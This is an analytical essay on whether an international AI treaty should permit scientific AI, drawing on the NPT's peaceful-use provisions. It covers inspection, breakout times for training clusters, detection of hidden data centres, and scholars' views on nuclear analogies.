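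Evo 2 has learned patterns in DNA and cannot write software or plan a project, so "scientific" describes the system itself. When applied to a general model, the word describes only what somebody asks it to do. A model that can write difficult proofs can probably also help with the mathematics of training better models, and its owner would only have to ask it a different question.

Peaceful nuclear explosives posed a similar problem, because examining the device could not show whether its owner would use it to dig a canal or destroy a city. India's claim in 1974 that its nuclear test was peaceful depended on the purpose of the explosion, because its supply agreements with Canada and the United States left "peaceful purposes" undefined. A developer who described a general model as scientific would be making the same kind of claim.

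Unlike a peaceful nuclear explosive, which was already a finished bomb, a general model that helps mathematicians is not superintelligence. It is more like uranium enriched to 5 percent, which has a civilian use but also represents much of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. An engineer can calculate how much enrichment work remains, but nobody can calculate how much work remains between a general model and superintelligence.

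AI inspectors would have one advantage over anyone trying to judge a nuclear explosive: they could examine how a developer was making the model. Under the draft, a developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP must first show the inspectorate all the code and data, and must hand over copies of the partly trained model on request. The inspectorate can pause the run if the copies show worrying abilities. A model trained only on protein sequences will not become a capable general assistant. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a 2024 study in which Hickey drew a similar lesson from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that inspection depends on making permitted systems technically distinguishable from forbidden ones.

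A rule based on training data would permit Evo 2's successors and prohibit a new general model, whatever its owner promised to use it for. Inspectors could enforce this rule fairly well. However, many scientists would want a system that reads the literature, plans experiments and writes the software to analyse them, which requires broad abilities. As general models became better at science, scientists would lose more under the rule, and governments would press harder for an exception.

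An exception for general models would also create a risk that a large project with an honest scientific purpose becomes the prohibited project by accident, because nobody knows how much more training would produce superintelligence. Scher compared this uncertainty to driving towards a cliff in fog. Nuclear power carries no equivalent risk, since nobody makes a nuclear weapon by accident while running a power station.

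### What a departing or cheating country keeps

The draft requires a country to give up its large chip clusters before it leaves the agreement, and the NPT has no such rule. A government willing to break an agreement may also refuse to surrender its hardware, so the rule mainly helps by alerting other members when a country keeps its chips.

Even a country that obeyed would keep its engineers' knowledge, and it could keep copies of its models. A model's weights, the final values of its parameters, are stored as a computer file. Those of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model trained with three times the draft's limit on computation, fit on a single large hard drive. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose developers had published the weights.

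Model weights are much harder to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh and seal a country's 8 kg of plutonium and check later that it is still there, but they cannot know how many copies of a model's weights exist, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact. The draft limits further training of old models to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s could reach in about 73 days. A small hidden cluster is therefore more useful for modifying a powerful model that someone else has trained than for training a new one.

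AI chips are easier to control than plutonium, partly because they typically work for only a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. A country that hid 10,000 chips on the day it left the agreement would have a shrinking and increasingly outdated stock unless it could make or smuggle more.

A country could also do much of its science on chips in other countries. If its hospitals rented computing time abroad, it would gain trained staff, results and perhaps some model weights, but no hardware. This resembles buying reactor fuel instead of building an enrichment plant, and governments that dislike depending on foreign suppliers would object to it for the same reasons.

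### How fast a cluster could break the limit

Nobody can calculate the breakout time for superintelligence, but the draft's assumptions show how quickly a given number of chips could complete a given amount of training.

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that AI training can use. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic. The time in seconds is then

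time = training compute / (number of chips × 9.9 × 10^14).

For 16 chips and 10^24 FLOP, this gives 63 million seconds, or two years, as the draft states. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The compute in the last column is 500 times the draft's limit and close to outside estimates for the largest training runs of 2025.

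| H100 chips | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (largest unmonitored cluster) | 2 years | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| 2,000 (roughly what Evo 2 used) | 6 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

A cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the draft's limit in little more than a day. An enrichment plant that produces a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium in three days gives a country enough for a weapon, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is weaker than many that the public already uses. The limit is low partly to provide this margin. The 58 days in the last column are a better measure of the danger, because a run of that size would produce a model near the 2025 frontier, and perhaps a better one if training methods had improved since.

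The last column also shows a large gap in time between specialised science and everything else. A company or government with 100,000 chips would need two months to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while a laboratory with enough chips to train Evo 2 would need eight years, and many of its chips would wear out before then.

The calculation leaves out several things that would slow a real project. Engineers make mistakes, restart failed runs, collect data, test ideas on a smaller scale and do more training at the end. They would also have to rewire a site that had been running chatbots over slow connections. The calculation also leaves out things that would speed a project up. Newer chips are faster than the H100, and a cheat could start from an existing model. If methods kept improving threefold a year, as they have in the past, two years of secret research would cut the 58 days to six and a half. A government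 might also use its chips to run thousands of copies of a capable model as researchers, which requires no large training run.

The largest omission is the amount of computing that superintelligence requires. It might take far more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. If so, a country that broke out would still have years of work ahead. But the permitted models may already be close to superintelligence, in which case a timetable based on large training runs would overstate how long a breakout would take.

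### Noticing and responding

Large clusters are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Large sites are easier to find partly because they use so much electricity. Scher estimated that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 draws as much as a medium-sized or large town. A secret centrifuge plant capable of making material for a bomb might draw much less, only a few hundred kilowatts.

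At a declared site, inspectors would know at once if the owner expelled them or began an unapproved run. A suspicion about an undeclared site would take longer to settle. Under the draft, a country has five days to explain itself, then 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. In those six days, 10,000 chips could train a model the size of gpt-oss-120B. A week's delay would matter little at that scale, and in an emergency members need not wait for the full procedure.

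Challenge inspections also require the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China, the members most able to build superintelligence, could each block an inspection of itself. The two countries would still watch each other with their own satellites and spies.

After detection, other governments have to act. They could cut off chip supplies or sabotage the site, and the draft permits military attack as a last resort. A working data centre is easier to attack than a stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, because it is large, fixed and needs steady power, while a government can move the uranium into a tunnel. Attacking the computers would stop a training run but would not recover any weights already copied elsewhere. It is much less certain that anyone would attack an American or Chinese data centre and risk a war between nuclear powers.

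Whether other members would have enough time to respond therefore depends on who is cheating. They probably would if the cheater were a small member with a few thousand chips for medical research. The United States or China could start a frontier-scale training run within days and finish it within months, and the main obstacle would be fear of how the other would react.

### The price of forbidding it

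*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security agreements and finds that some use shared benefits to attract members. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. The chemical weapons treaty, which has 193 members, permits limited uses of otherwise forbidden chemicals, such as in medicine and research. These cases show that governments like to include benefits, but they don't show how many countries would have stayed away without them.

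A wider ban on AI would probably be expensive. Scher compared it with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those chemicals had annual sales of about $10 billion at the time, whereas investors valued Nvidia alone at $4 trillion when he spoke. Annual sales and share value are different measures, so the true ratio is smaller than those figures suggest, but it is still large enough that governments and firms would resist a ban on all advanced AI far more than they resisted that treaty.

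Most of that value, however, comes from general commercial AI rather than science. If governments kept chatbots but gave up specialised science such as new protein models, they would lose relatively little business, but they would anger patients and researchers. They would also gain almost no extra safety, because the other uses of chips would still be legal.

The claim that a wider ban would weaken inspection is less convincing. If the agreement prohibited all large clusters of AI chips, inspectors would not have to determine what each one was being used for. Any large cluster they found would be a violation, just as any uranium mine outside the control of the authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report would have been. Scher and colleagues considered a halt to chip production and noted that inspectors would still have to monitor the factories, but that their task there would be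 simpler.

Permission gives owners a reason to declare their chips. A hospital that declares its chips can keep using them, but under a complete ban, declaring them would mean losing them. Some owners would then hide their chips, and even a few hundred would be hard to find. Governments would also lose regular contact with researchers, and with it a chance to hear about forbidden work. A complete ban would make each discovery easier to judge, but fewer owners would probably declare their chips voluntarily.

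Governments could permit only some scientific AI by allowing people to run existing models, allowing new specialised models under inspection, and refusing new general ones. The draft would do roughly this unless its governing bodies used the carve-out clause to permit more. The full four-premise argument applies mainly to new general models for science and the very large clusters that would train them.

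### Differences that change the argument

The NPT helped spread nuclear technology to countries that did not have it. In 1955, under a separate agreement that predated the treaty, Canada offered India a reactor that India might have needed many years to build itself. In the United States and China, by contrast, exempting scientific AI from a ban would mainly preserve an existing ability, because companies there already have the chips, engineers and models.

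Removing the carve-out would therefore not erase what these countries already know. They would be slower to start again if their engineers had spent ten years doing something else, but they would still know that large models work and roughly how to train them. But if a country received its first large cluster as a reward for joining, the agreement would supply new capability, much as nuclear cooperation did. In that case, the inputs deserve the caution that nuclear suppliers now apply to enrichment plants.

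Private firms hold most of this capability, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Scher listed this among the main differences between the two. A firm cannot withdraw from a treaty, and it finds it harder than a government does to defy the police or keep employees from talking. But more firms than governments stand to gain from a loose definition of "scientific", and a government could take over a firm's data centres whenever it decided to leave the treaty. Inspectors would also have to protect trade secrets. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because it might expose companies' proprietary information.

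A single failure of an AI agreement might also be irreversible. The NPT survived North Korea's withdrawal and its development of a bomb, and other countries have deterred North Korea from using the weapon. Scher and colleagues argue that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so an AI agreement with the NPT's record would have failed. If they are right, a carve-out acceptable in a nuclear treaty could be unacceptable in an AI agreement, even with a much smaller chance of misuse.

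The same belief reduces the incentive to cheat. Scher called superintelligence self-destructive because a government gains nothing from a system it cannot control, whereas it gains security from a bomb. This would restrain leaders who shared his view of the danger. But an agreement has to stop the leaders who think their own scientists could control the system, and they would expect an enormous advantage over every country that had kept its promise.

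### Scholars for and against nuclear comparisons

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison for three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. Second, nuclear programmes need plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively. They cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China and expect Chinese firms to catch up with today's leading manufacturers. Third, a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, but better AI brings a gradual advantage. They recommend standards for particular uses, like those for aviation or drugs.

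These are strong objections to copying the NPT, but most make the problem of permitted use worse. If AI has far more legitimate uses than nuclear energy, an agreement must permit far more. If its advantages grow gradually, each permitted improvement has some value to a rival, and inspectors have no obvious last step to guard. The objection about inputs does not make the problem worse, because if anyone can obtain enough chips, permitted science supplies little that a prohibited project could not get elsewhere. In that case, however, limits on training would not work either. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its maker a lasting lead, though they call it an unproven concept.

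Other writers find the nuclear institutions useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the NPT, the IAEA and the chemical weapons regime the best precedents for binding rules with inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" as AI's version of the NPT, alongside an international inspection agency and national regulation. It also notes that the nuclear institutions took decades to develop, which would be too slow if AI leaves only a few years.

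Sastry and colleagues take a middle position in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They accept that the nuclear comparison has limits, but note that the world has produced a lot of nuclear power safely and has never suffered an act of nuclear terrorism. They think the nuclear regimes probably deserve some of the credit. They suggest that controls on computing may affect when an AI capability spreads more than whether it does. On that view, a carve-out would be reasonable if it only slightly shortened the delay the ban was meant to achieve.

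Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that critics misunderstand the purpose of many of these comparisons. A comparison can supply useful concepts or a warning even if the two technologies are not alike, and finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. This is a fair defence of studying the peaceful-use right, as long as evidence about chips and models comes from AI and not from reactors.

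Several of the works that Hatz reviews propose sharing AI's benefits in return for restraint. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" borrows from Eisenhower's programme, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an "NPT+" that would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent. Hatz describes none that examines the danger in Article IV, which is that members could use permitted technology to prepare for the forbidden kind. A footnote does refer readers to Klein and Patrick (2024) on the NPT's "peaceful uses" as an analogy. Horowitz and Kahn do not discuss this danger. Scher and colleagues come closest. They worry that a country could join an agreement, build a chip industry and then withdraw, but they apply this concern to chip factories, not to scientific AI as a whole.
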